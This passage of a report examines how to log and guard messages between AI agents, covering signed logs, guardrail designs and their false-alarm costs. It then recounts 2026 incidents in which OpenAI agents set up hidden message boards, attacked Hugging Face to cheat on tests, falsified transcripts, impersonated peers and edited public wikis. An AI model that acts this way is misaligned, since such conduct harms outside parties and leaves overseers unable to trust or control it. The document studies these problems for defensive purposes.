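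In May 2020, DigiCert shut down another log because attackers might have obtained its signing key (DigiCert, 2020). The possible compromise did limited harm because Chrome required timestamps from two different logs for every certificate, as Böck explains in *Private Key of DigiCert Certificate Transparency Log Compromised*. Requiring receipts from two logs with separate keys would give similar protection to important messages between agents.

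Messages between agents often contain customer data or trade secrets, so a company can publish the root of its log but can't let the public search the entries for suspicious ones. Fewer people will therefore check these logs than check the logs of web certificates, which are public.

### Logs shared by several companies

If agents A and B belong to different companies, each company can protect itself with signed receipts. Agent A's software signs every message it sends. Agent B's software checks the signature and returns a signed receipt containing the message's hash and the time. Both companies log the message and the receipt. If agent A's company deletes the message, agent B's company can still produce the signed copy. If agent B's company denies receiving the message, agent A's company can show the receipt. These signatures and receipts deal with the forgeries and denials that Venkatraman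 and Singh left for later work. Agent B's company can still refuse to send a receipt, so agent A's software should treat a message as undelivered until the receipt arrives.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) builds a shared record from such messages, mainly for fleets of robots commanded by language models. Each message carries its author's signature and cites the earlier messages it acts on. At regular intervals, a recorder signs the Merkle root of the latest messages and chains it to the previous interval's record. The robot maker, the software supplier, the factory operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold the same root.

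The citations and receipts help an auditor find gaps. If a citation or receipt refers to a message that isn't in the record, Du and Chen classify that message as missing and treat it as an explicit uncertainty. They assume that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel and that nobody steals a signing key. If agents also communicate through a shared folder, for example, the record may look complete when it isn't.

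Companies that don't want to share their logs can share references to them. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company publish a signed pointer to an event, with a few details that are safe to disclose, such as a version number and a hash. A partner can then check any document it receives later against the hash, as with an archived protocol document.

The keeper of a shared log can maintain two versions of it. For example, the keeper could show the regulator a log without entry 3 and show the insurer the full one. Both versions would have valid signatures, and every proof would work within its own version. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a keeper can get around their checks this way, and conclude that users have to treat the log as a trusted third party. *Follow up from weekly meet*, a message on the mailing list of the transparency-log project Sigsum, includes these split views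 in a list of past log incidents, along with late logging and possible key theft.

If the keeper has given the regulator and the insurer conflicting logs, they can detect this by comparing the signed roots. Two different roots for the same number of entries prove that the logs differ, and the keeper can't disown either root because it signed both. If one log is longer, they can ask for a consistency proof that it extends the shorter one, which the keeper won't be able to provide.

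Outside parties called witnesses can make this comparison routinely. A witness signs a log's root only after checking that the root is consistent with every earlier root it has signed from that log. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that a log is append-only, while several are needed to show that all readers see the same log. Witnesses don't look at the entries, so a company can use them without disclosing its messages.

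The more signatures readers require, the more witnesses would have to cheat to make a split view possible. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers accept only roots signed by at least four. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness would never do. In general, if readers require N signatures from M witnesses, at least 2N − M witnesses have to cheat. If readers required only three of five, one dishonest witness could be enough. But requiring four means readers can't accept new roots when two witnesses are offline.

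Public witness networks are still young. transparency.dev reports 15 dedicated witness devices with custodians around the world, but one team is behind the whole network, and the organization wants more independent operators. According to its *Certificate Transparency* page, the network operator IPng runs witnesses for testing and staging, and its production witness is under construction.

Business partners can do some of this work for each other. Maniatis and Baker (2002), in *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement*, proposed linking the histories of services that don't trust one another. With agents, each company could attach its latest signed root to every message it sends, and its partners could save the roots in their own logs. To rewrite its history unnoticed, a company would then need the help of every partner it had dealt with since the altered entry. This suits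 agents that change partners often, because each new partner also holds evidence. The partners still have to compare the roots they've saved.

### Would a blockchain be better?

A blockchain is also a chain of hashes, but many computers keep copies of it and follow a common procedure to agree on what to add next. A digital currency needs this agreement to prevent people from spending the same coin twice, since everyone must agree on which of two conflicting payments came first. Auditing is usually an easier problem, because two messages from agent A don't conflict in this way. Signatures, Merkle proofs and witnesses are enough to show an auditor that both messages are still in the log, that nobody has changed them, and that everyone sees the same log.

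A log on a blockchain survives if one company deletes its copy, and no single company decides which entries to accept. The keeper of a plain log can refuse to record an embarrassing message or lose the whole log, and witnesses can do nothing about either. But companies using a blockchain have to run the agreement procedure and wait for it before an entry is final, and on a public blockchain they usually pay a fee as well. If they store the messages themselves on it, they also can't easily delete personal data when the law requires it.

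Companies can get most of the benefit of a blockchain by keeping a signed log, storing copies with several parties and publishing only the log's root somewhere they can't change it. They could publish the root on a blockchain, but Crosby and Wallach mention that a newspaper would do. Du and Chen describe their record as public "in the blockchain sense", but a designated recorder adds the entries, so it works much like a signed log with several holders. A full blockchain makes most sense for companies that can't agree on who should keep the log, though they might also find it hard to agree on the blockchain's rules.

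### An unaltered record can still be wrong

All of these methods can show that nobody has changed an entry since it reached the log, but not that the entry was true. If agent B writes "the operator approved this email" when the operator did not, the hash chain preserves the false statement just as it would a true one. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client can insert garbage. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checking that a log's operator behaves correctly from checking that the entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people easily forget some of the checks and assume that the log is fully verified.

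These methods also can't show that the log is complete. If an email was never logged, the chain looks the same as if nobody had sent it. Numbering each agent's messages helps if a later message reaches the log, because the auditor can see that number 17 is missing between 16 and 18. But if agent B sends an email by a route that the log doesn't cover, the email has no number, so its absence leaves no gap in the sequence.

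The auditor has to settle such questions with evidence from someone other than the agent:

| Question | What the hashes and signatures can show | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the operator approve the email? | Agent B's software logged a claim of approval | The operator's own signature on the approval |
| Did agent B send only one email? | The log has always had one entry for an email | The mail server's list of sent messages |
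| Did the skill return the payment history? | Nobody has changed the logged reply | The outside service's record of what it sent |
| Did agent A write this message? | Someone with agent A's key signed it | Evidence of who could use the key |

For the same reason, the agents should not write the record themselves. A company can route all their messages and tool calls through a separate program that copies each one into the log before passing it on. This program should run on a different machine, under an account the agents can't use, and its signing key should never be on a machine where they can run code. The agents should have no permission to stop the program, change its settings or write to its storage. An entry then means that a message passed through the program at the recorded time, even if the message is false.

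The company also has to block every route agents could use to communicate except the one through the recorder. If agent B can open its own network connection, the recorder will miss whatever it sends that way. Blocking these routes gets harder when agents can bring in new partners or install new tools, because each may add a route that nobody has thought to block.

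## What do guardrails on messages stop, and what do they cost the agents?

A recorder that every message has to pass through can also serve as a guardrail, a check that can allow, block or hold a message or action while the system runs. In the email case, a guardrail that held every email containing payment data might have prevented the disclosure. But guardrails also stop harmless work, and some are effective only if agents write messages that the guardrail can interpret.

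### Where a check can act

A check in the sender's software runs before a message leaves, so it can stop data from reaching anyone else. It can also use information that the message doesn't contain, such as agent B's instructions. But a company can install such a check only in its own agents.

A gateway checks messages in transit. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that run on Kubernetes, puts a gateway between agents and their tools, and between one agent and another. For each request, the gateway sends a policy engine the identity of the agent, user and tool, along with the arguments and session details. The arguments matter because the same tool can do routine or drastic things. For example, a tool that sets how many copies of a service run can set the number to ten, which is ordinary, or to zero, which switches the service off.

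A check on receipt protects a company even if its partners have no guardrails. For example, the gateway can label a tool's reply with its origin, so the receiving agent's software can present the text to the model as quoted material and not as instructions. But once another firm has received the payment history, rejecting the message won't undo the disclosure.

A check can also do more than allow, block or hold an action. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends pairing every tool that acts with one that only proposes the action. Agent B could then save the email as a draft for a person to review and carry on with other work in the meantime.

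Guardrails help auditors too because, as Nian and colleagues point out, they can record blocked, held and approved actions as separate events.

### What each kind of check restricts

Envelope checks can be simple and fast because they use only a message's outer fields. *Governed MCP* (2026), a design for an operating system that checks tool calls in six layers, starts with three checks that don't interpret any text. They check whether the request matches the tool's declared format, how far the operator trusts the agent, and how many requests the agent has made recently.

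Content checks look for forbidden material, either with fixed text patterns or with a language model. Patterns are fast but easily miss things. The pattern filter in *Governed MCP* takes 7.5 microseconds on average, but by itself it caught about 13 of 50 adversarial prompts in one benchmark. A pattern that looks for card numbers also fails if two agents have agreed on a code for them. The company can have the guardrail decode such messages first if it has the protocol document before the message goes out.

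Checks on patterns of behaviour compare an action with what came before it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review, distinguishes them from checks on single calls and notes that they can enforce a rule across several calls only when the monitor observes those calls. A rule that forbids an agent to send outside emails after reading payment records therefore fails if the agent read the records through an unmonitored route.

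| Check | If agents change the format | If agents change the protocol | If agents change partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | No effect | Can block protocols that nobody has approved | Can block partners that nobody has registered |
| Content | May miss what it can't decode, or block it | Needs the new protocol document | No effect, unless the rule depends on the recipient |
| Behaviour | May report a change in message length or frequency | May report an unfamiliar sequence | May report an unfamiliar connection |

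Behaviour checks can block harmless work by agents that adapt, because many of these checks treat unfamiliar conduct as suspicious. Agent-Sentry, for instance, learns the usual sequences of actions from past runs. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), it stopped 94.3% of successful injections (instructions planted in material that an agent reads), but also 4.9% of harmless runs. The share of harmless runs stopped would probably be higher for agents that keep changing their procedures.

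*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that makes one plan per task from only the objective and the list of tools. Ordinary code compares each tool call with the plan, and a reasoning model examines only the calls that don't fit. If agent B discovers halfway through that a contract is in Portuguese, a call to a translation service won't be in the plan. The reasoning model then has to work out that the call is legitimate, which a fixed rule could not do.

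### Aegis

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, present a guardrail for tool calls that works with 14 agent frameworks. A call goes through these steps:

1. The agent's model asks to use a tool. Aegis's code inside the agent's program intercepts the request and suspends the call.
2. A gateway extracts all the text from the request, including text nested many levels deep. If there is too much to extract, it treats the request as suspicious.
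3. The gateway compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, which include database commands, sensitive files and personal data.
4. It checks the request against the company's policies. Low-risk and medium-risk calls go ahead, calls that violate a policy fail, and other high-risk calls wait for a person.
5. It signs the decision and adds it to a hash chain.

While a tool call is waiting for review, the agent can't use any tool or call its model. The reviewer sees the tool's name, the full arguments and the reasons for the hold, and has five minutes to decide.

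Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite before they ran. Yuan, Su and Zhao assembled the suite from known techniques, so the result shows that the patterns cover familiar attacks, and they acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of all attacks, a perfect score would show only, with 95% confidence, that Aegis misses no more than about 6% of them. The suite also has no category for leaks of personal data, and only two of its attacks involve data exfiltration, so it provides little evidence of whether Aegis would have stopped the email.

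Aegis checks tool calls, not messages. If agent A contacts agent B through a tool, Aegis checks the request. But many frameworks insert one agent's output directly into another agent's input, which leaves no call to intercept. In such a system, Aegis could have held agent B's email but not agent A's request for too much data. Yuan, Su and Zhao leave tracking a risk from one agent to the next for future work. They also exclude calls made outside the software that Aegis instruments.

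### What false alarms cost

On 500 harmless calls, Aegis raised six false alarms, a rate of 1.2%. This is low for a single call, but an agent may make hundreds of calls in one task. At this rate, a task with 200 calls would have an average of 200 × 0.012 = 2.4 false alarms. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.988²⁰⁰, or about 91%. To reduce that probability to 10%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1,900 calls.

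Six errors are also too few to establish the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.4% to 2.6%, so the chance of interrupting a harmless 200-call task could be from 59% to over 99%.

The software causes little delay. In a local test of 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, or less than two seconds over 200 calls. A single reply from a language model usually takes between one and 30 seconds. Waiting for a person to review a call takes much longer. If all 2.4 false alarms in the task led to holds that lasted the full five minutes, they would add 12 minutes. A company that ran 1,000 such tasks a day would have 2,400 harmless calls to review each day, which would take 40 hours at one minute each. Reviewers who hardly ever see a harmful call may also start approving everything.

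The errors were not independent, because all six were legitimate database queries that used "or" in their search conditions, such as a search for customers in Lisbon or Porto. Such queries resemble a common attack. An agent that needs them would trigger the alarm repeatedly, while other agents might never trigger it. The company can fix this by making an exception for one tool and keeping the pattern for the rest. So before switching a guardrail on, the company should measure false alarms separately for each tool and kind of task.

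### Sending only some actions to a language model

Fixed patterns can't take account of what an agent is trying to do. A language model can, but having one examine every action takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) combines the two. A gate, made up of rules that need little computation, checks each action before the agent takes it. Some rules apply to a single action, such as editing a file, and others to a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out.

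If a rule fires, a language model reads the agent's task description and recent records. The records use AlSayyad and colleagues' three surfaces, so they include the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. The model labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious label or three suspicious ones, the framework flags the agent, blocks the action, terminates the agent and saves an incident report.

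A second language model improves the gate. It starts with one rule, which sends every action that changes something or transmits information to the auditing model. After each round, it studies the mistakes and proposes new rules and new instructions for the auditing model. Zhang and colleagues accept a revision only if it increases

J = TPR − FPR − λC/C₀

where TPR is the share of harmful runs flagged, FPR is the share of harmless runs flagged, C is the average number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) per run, and C₀ is that number for the original gate. They set λ to 0.1, so cutting the token cost by half of its original level is worth as much as detecting an extra 5% of the harmful runs.

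They tested the result on 149 recorded runs of office tasks, 81 of them harmful:

| | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Model audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model audits every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Original gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Improved gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The improved gate saved 69% of the tokens and halved the false alarms, but it detected fewer harmful runs. It missed ten that auditing every action caught. In five of these, the gate let the relevant action through unaudited. Two of those five involved browser clicks, which the log identified by button number, not label, so better records would have helped the guardrail as well as a later auditor. In the other five runs, the model examined the right action but judged it too leniently.

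The 72.8% detection rate includes cases where the auditing model's provider refused to process a trace, apparently because the trace contained harmful material. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as an alarm, and refusals account for 14 of the 59 detections. Without them, the rate could be as low as 55.6%. Treating a refusal as an alarm is sensible in a live system, but it makes the guardrail depend on the provider's policy, which may change.

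The false-alarm rate varied even more. On Zhang and colleagues' separate validation runs, the improved gate flagged 24.2% of harmless runs, compared with 12.1% for the original gate. Some of those runs repeatedly led the model to label harmless actions suspicious. A company therefore can't assume that its own false-alarm rate would be 5.9%.

A false alarm is also more disruptive here than in Aegis, because the framework terminates the agent instead of holding one call. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, the framework would stop about 80 harmless runs for every harmful one, at the rates measured in the test. When harm is this rare, holding the action for a person to review would make more sense.

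Zhang and colleagues also simulated two multi-agent systems, with ten harmful and ten harmless runs in each. The gated audit flagged every harmful run and no harmless ones, and used 82% and 86% fewer tokens, respectively, than a full audit. But with only ten harmless runs per system, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 25%. The gate also fired only once in one system's harmless runs and never in the other's, so the savings would be smaller in an office where agents handle sensitive data all day.

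The benchmark runs were recordings, so no agent had to find another way to finish its task after a guardrail blocked a message. The study therefore measures the overhead of monitoring agents, but not how much less they get done.

### Watching the whole network

Some problems aren't visible in any single message. If 50 agents share a supply of computing time, a few of them can crowd out the rest through requests that each look reasonable. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes a framework that looks for such problems, estimates which agents are responsible and intervenes. A March 2026 revision adds detail about the method and new experiments.

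The framework finds changes with a running total known as CUSUM. At each step, it updates the total S as follows:

S ← max(0, S + Z − μ − δ)

Z is the current measurement, μ is its normal value and δ is an allowance for ordinary variation. When S reaches a threshold, the framework raises an alarm and resets S to zero. Suppose two agents normally exchange ten messages an hour, the allowance is two and the threshold is ten. If they start exchanging 15, S grows by three an hour and reaches the threshold in the fourth hour. A single busy hour would raise S to three, and two normal hours would bring it back to zero. The framework also adjusts the threshold over time to keep false alarms within a set limit.

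To assign responsibility, it builds an influence graph, which links two events if the earlier one statistically helps predict the later one. Each path from an agent's action to the problem has a weight of 0.8ⁿ, where n is the number of links. If agent B's action is one link from the problem and agent A's is two, their weights are 0.8 and 0.64, so agent B gets 56% of the responsibility. A link doesn't establish causation, since two agents that respond to the same outside event could also end up linked.

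Interventions have a budget and become stricter in stages. The framework first reduces the reward that the offending agents learn from. If they keep offending, it patches them to block the forbidden outputs. If it detects possible collusion, it can also restrict communication between the agents involved. Alqithami proves that if an intervention makes a hostile agent lose more than it gains, the long-run share of compromised interactions stays below one. This guarantee is weak because it would still hold if 90% of interactions were compromised.

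The 2025 version claimed that interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90% of the configurations tested and significantly reduced inequality. The revision makes more modest claims. The framework reduced compromised interactions in 96% of 324 simulated settings, compared with agents that learn without oversight, but the median reduction was only 11.9%. Collective welfare hardly changed, and interventions could increase inequality. When some agents turned hostile, the framework took a median of 71 steps to detect them. With 10% of the agents hostile, the agent it ranked as most responsible was the right one in 97% of cases, excluding those where it produced no score.

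The framework also became less effective in larger networks. Without hostile agents, the reduction was 6.2% for 200 agents and 1.5% for 500. In a test with 50 agents, the share of compromised interactions was 0.626 with the full framework and 0.627 with patches alone. It was 0.754 with penalties alone, the same as with detection alone. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from the patches, which blocked what agents could do.

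A fixed limit on each agent's requests removed all the violations, by construction. In a second game about contributions to a common pool, it also produced higher average welfare than the framework did. So if a company already knows which limit it wants, it should probably set that limit. CUSUM is more useful for changes that nobody wrote a rule about. All these results come from simulations of simple learning agents, not language models that write to each other, so they show how the method works but not how well it would handle real messages.

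### Does a strict format make agents less capable?

A company can make content easier to check by restricting how agents write. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes two firewalls that do this. One converts each incoming message from another agent into a closed, structured protocol and drops whatever doesn't fit, including attempts at manipulation. The other limits outgoing information to the detail the task needs. In tests with hundreds of simulated attacks on privacy and security, the firewalls made the attacks much less successful without reducing task performance.

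Earlier evidence was less encouraging. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-form answers with answers in formats such as JSON, which arranges text in labelled fields. Strict formats made models worse at reasoning tasks, though they sometimes helped with classification. The order of the fields partly explained the worse reasoning. In one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo filled in the answer field before the reasoning field, so it couldn't work the problem out first.

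The software company .txt, which sells tools for structured output and so had a commercial interest in the result, replied that the comparison had used poorly matched prompts. In its own tests with better prompts, structured answers did slightly better than free ones. Later research also suggests that structure itself isn't the main problem. *CRANE* (Banerjee et al., 2025) let models reason freely and enforced a format only on the final answer. On difficult reasoning tasks, this was up to ten percentage points more accurate than the methods it was compared with, including fully constrained and unconstrained output.

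So agents A and B could work in free text and send each other a structured result. This would preserve most of their ability to reason, though the company would still have to log the free text to audit their reasoning. But the studies by Tam, .txt and Banerjee tested single models on questions with known answers. They don't show what happens when an agent needs to pass on something that has no suitable field, such as the news that a customer's husband had died. A firewall that drops whatever doesn't fit could lose that news, and average performance might barely change, because most customers' requests do fit.

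### When agents learn from the monitor

Guardrails can also become less reliable if developers use their alarms to train the agents. Suppose an agent receives one point for finishing a task and loses one point if a monitor flags its messages. It can avoid the penalty by giving up the forbidden conduct, or by continuing it and writing messages that the monitor doesn't flag. If the forbidden conduct also helps the agent finish tasks, training will tend to favour hiding it rather than giving it up.

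Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found this effect in a model's written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, they used one language model to detect when another was cheating on programming tasks. When they penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, cheating fell at first. With more training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning, so the monitor missed most of the cheating. They recommend that developers avoid strong training pressure on reasoning they want to monitor.

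Developers can follow this advice by rewarding a model for its actions and results, and using the monitor's verdicts on its reasoning only to investigate or stop it. Zhang and colleagues' method fits this advice because it uses past mistakes to change the gate and the auditing instructions, and leaves the agents unchanged. In Alqithami's framework, by contrast, agents learn from a reward that falls after an alarm, which might teach them to stay just below the alarm threshold.

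The separation is harder to maintain for messages than for private reasoning. Messages affect whether the agents finish their task, so training on results also shapes how agents write to each other. A company can at least keep a second monitor whose verdicts never influence training. If the first monitor reports fewer problems over time while the second reports as many as before, the agents have probably learned to write messages that the first one doesn't flag.

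The same thing can happen without training. An engineer who keeps rewriting agent B's instructions until the alarms stop is also selecting for messages that pass the check. The company should therefore log changes to the instructions and test each new version with a monitor the engineer didn't use.

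## What happens when agents communicate where nobody keeps a record?

Recorders and guardrails only work on messages that pass through them. Between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI exchanged tens of thousands of messages by a route that nobody had set up for messages. Hundreds of the agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two reports from 26 August 2026 describe what happened. One is OpenAI's own technical report on the incident. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They studied data that OpenAI supplied.

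### An unplanned message board

OpenAI was running the agents in training and in tests, including tests of their hacking skills, and meant each agent to work alone. The agents got software packages from an internal service that many of them shared. On 12 May, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note on this service, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began writing their own. To do this, they needed only the credentials OpenAI had given them for fetching packages.

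OpenAI also has an official tool that lets its models work together. A complete log of that tool would have contained none of the messages on the board, yet an auditor who counted only messages sent through the tool would have reported 100% coverage.

Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July. That week, about 1,200 agents used the main board and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attackers were mostly looking for information about how the test was scored, so they could cheat.

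Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete honestly. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An auditor with limited time should therefore look first at agents that are stuck.

### The warnings that staff received

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the board before the attack:

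| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
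| 4–5 July | The service failed under the agents' heavy use, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it and withdrew the shared credentials; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual account activity led responders to Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | They stopped the test, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and contacted Hugging Face |

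The first two rows show that the board wasn't especially hard to find. Staff saw it in May, and responders traced an alert to it on 27 June, two weeks before the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the board or how significant the communication was when they dealt with the outage in July. To fix this, the company needed a rule that communication between supposedly isolated agents is serious in itself, and someone with the duty to act on it, rather than a better log.

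OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the connection by comparing their records. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders asked Hugging Face about the credentials they had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation.

The agents didn't alert a human either. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts, the step-by-step records of each agent's actions and reasoning, and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some of these agents thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. A company could at least give its agents an address for such reports, though with so few cases it's hard to say how many would use it.

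### How the agents rebuilt the board

The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents were using it to exchange messages again, in a different form. OpenAI points out that these agents had been trained while the old board existed. However, Wijk and colleagues found that the agent that started the main board didn't know about another board opened about five hours earlier. If agents can come up with the same idea separately, closing one board won't keep them from communicating for long.

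The new board soon had its own conventions. Agents adopted names, marked messages as questions, requests or results, and worked out how to send files in pieces. Wijk and colleagues counted how often agents used some of these conventions, among roughly 63,000 messages that weren't files (a message can fall into more than one row):

| Convention | Purpose | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed messages | To reach a particular agent | 24,778 |
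| Mailboxes | To keep messages for one agent or topic together | 19,504 |
| Coordination messages | To divide up work and avoid conflicts | 3,810 |
| Signed messages | To show that messages came from the same sender | 429 |

Such a change can spread quickly, as mailboxes did. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent found the board's main list too long and seems to have reinvented mailboxes. Other agents then copied the idea.

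Some agents also took charge of others. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. To avoid conflicts, agents named owners for shared files and used words such as "hold", "stop" and "veto". When the owner of one file went quiet, a teammate announced a countdown, received no veto and took over. The owner later thanked the teammate. Another agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan, and went ahead when nobody did.

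An auditor could treat many of these messages as commitments. An agent that answers "I hold", for instance, commits to not acting for now. But silence counted as consent on this board, and the time allowed for objections varied. To judge whether an agent had permission, the auditor would need to know the deadline and whether the other agents could have read the message in time.

### Who wrote which message?

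Before the July outage, many agents used the same credentials for the package service. Sharing credentials is convenient for downloads, since the service only has to check that a request comes from a permitted program. But it makes the account name almost useless for identifying which agent sent a request. If 1,000 agents share an account, a log entry with that account's name could have come from any of them.

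OpenAI withdrew the shared credentials after the outage, but the new board let agents post under any name they chose, without checking who was writing. On 13 July, one agent apologized for accidentally impersonating another and setting off an action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues found at least 19 that published keys, and one that seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

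These signatures could show that two messages came from the same key, but not which agent held it, because nobody outside the board had vouched for the keys. The company could avoid this problem by issuing keys to the software around each agent. Wijk and colleagues could eventually trace almost any message to its author, but only because they also had the agents' transcripts.

### Falsified records

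The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either. In about 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues reviewed (at least 96), agents had falsified some records of tool calls, so the transcript didn't show what the tool had done. All the cases they found were small, easily recognized tests, and they can't rule out that they missed subtler ones.

The agents believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, and they wanted to fool it. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. The agents' written reasoning rarely mentioned hiding anything from people, but a record falsified to fool a scorer misleads a human auditor just as much.

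OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues, who hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, say agents did alter outputs in the transcripts they received. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts, but neither group says so. Since Wijk and colleagues give a count and describe specific cases, an auditor should assume that a transcript can contain false results.

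A hash chain preserves false entries too, so the auditor has to check the transcript against outside evidence. Wijk and colleagues also note that the agents' preparations for falsifying a record stayed visible in the transcript, so searching for those is worthwhile.

The copy of the message board may be incomplete or altered, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the service. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but found no successful attempt, and they think it unlikely that agents changed the copy in any important way. If OpenAI had been copying the board to separate storage every day, nobody would have to rely on that judgement.

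It's also unclear what remains of the board from before the outage. OpenAI says it preserved the old service's storage, but Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI also gave an assurance that the switch to a new service erased all the messages. The old messages may survive in the preserved storage, but Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the outage.

### What OpenAI concluded and changed

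OpenAI doesn't consider communication between agents a problem in itself. Its models learn to divide up work and exchange information through the official tool because this makes them faster. OpenAI thinks this training also led them to look for other agents where no such tool was available. In one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

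This view seems right but incomplete. Agents A and B couldn't have written to a customer together without exchanging messages, and a ban on communication would prevent most uses of multi-agent systems. But if OpenAI is right about the cause, a company that trains agents to cooperate through an approved channel may also make them more likely to open unapproved ones. OpenAI bases its explanation on reading the agents' past reasoning and reports no experiment comparing models with and without this training.

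OpenAI's planned changes to monitoring centre on the agents' written reasoning. It says that it has extended such monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and wants to cover every case in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event, and the most serious alerts go to someone on call at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work, whereas on 27 June staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

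OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after the breach, when it knew what to look for. Wijk and colleagues' remit did not include checking the planned remedies. The claim is still plausible, because these agents wrote quite openly about cheating. It would be less plausible for agents that had learned to keep such plans out of their reasoning, as the model in Baker and colleagues' experiment did.

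OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment in July. It is also adding an incident-response procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the model's developers intended. The procedure will define who may stop a run and which events staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents. In late August, OpenAI was still developing the escalation rules, a company-wide tool for stopping tests, and a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

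### A message board on a public website

Unapproved channels can also lie outside the company. On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen described in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* how agents had exchanged messages on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers. On the same day, Willison (2026) mentioned signs that other wikis were affected, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

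The agents were doing timed web research and were supposed to be able to read websites but not publish anything. Dima (2026), in *Agenți AI au folosit un site german pentru a comunica*, dates their first successful edit of DseWiki to 24 May. From 16 June, they coordinated more closely and posted answers for other agents that would get the same questions. Reuters reports more than 15,000 edits. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 names that agents gave themselves, which may not be the number of agents because one agent can use several names.

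The site's administrator did notice, and at the peak he was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents were creating about 400, according to Lacsina in *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. But he had no way of knowing whose agents they were. The four researchers found the site in late August, while searching the internet for unauthorized activity by agents. They inferred from names and server addresses that the agents were probably OpenAI's, but without the company's internal data they couldn't tell whether the agents were in training or being tested.

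OpenAI later confirmed the agents were its own and announced new rules for disclosing such incidents, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*. A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. Even so, it overlapped with the internal message board, so OpenAI could have shut down that board in June without affecting this one.

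Reuters later reported at least ten more affected sites and quoted a researcher as saying, "We have no idea how much is out there." The man who hosts six of the affected wikis said that OpenAI hadn't contacted him. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis and sent its servers millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that the website's operator discovered the problem here too.

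### Testing the boundary

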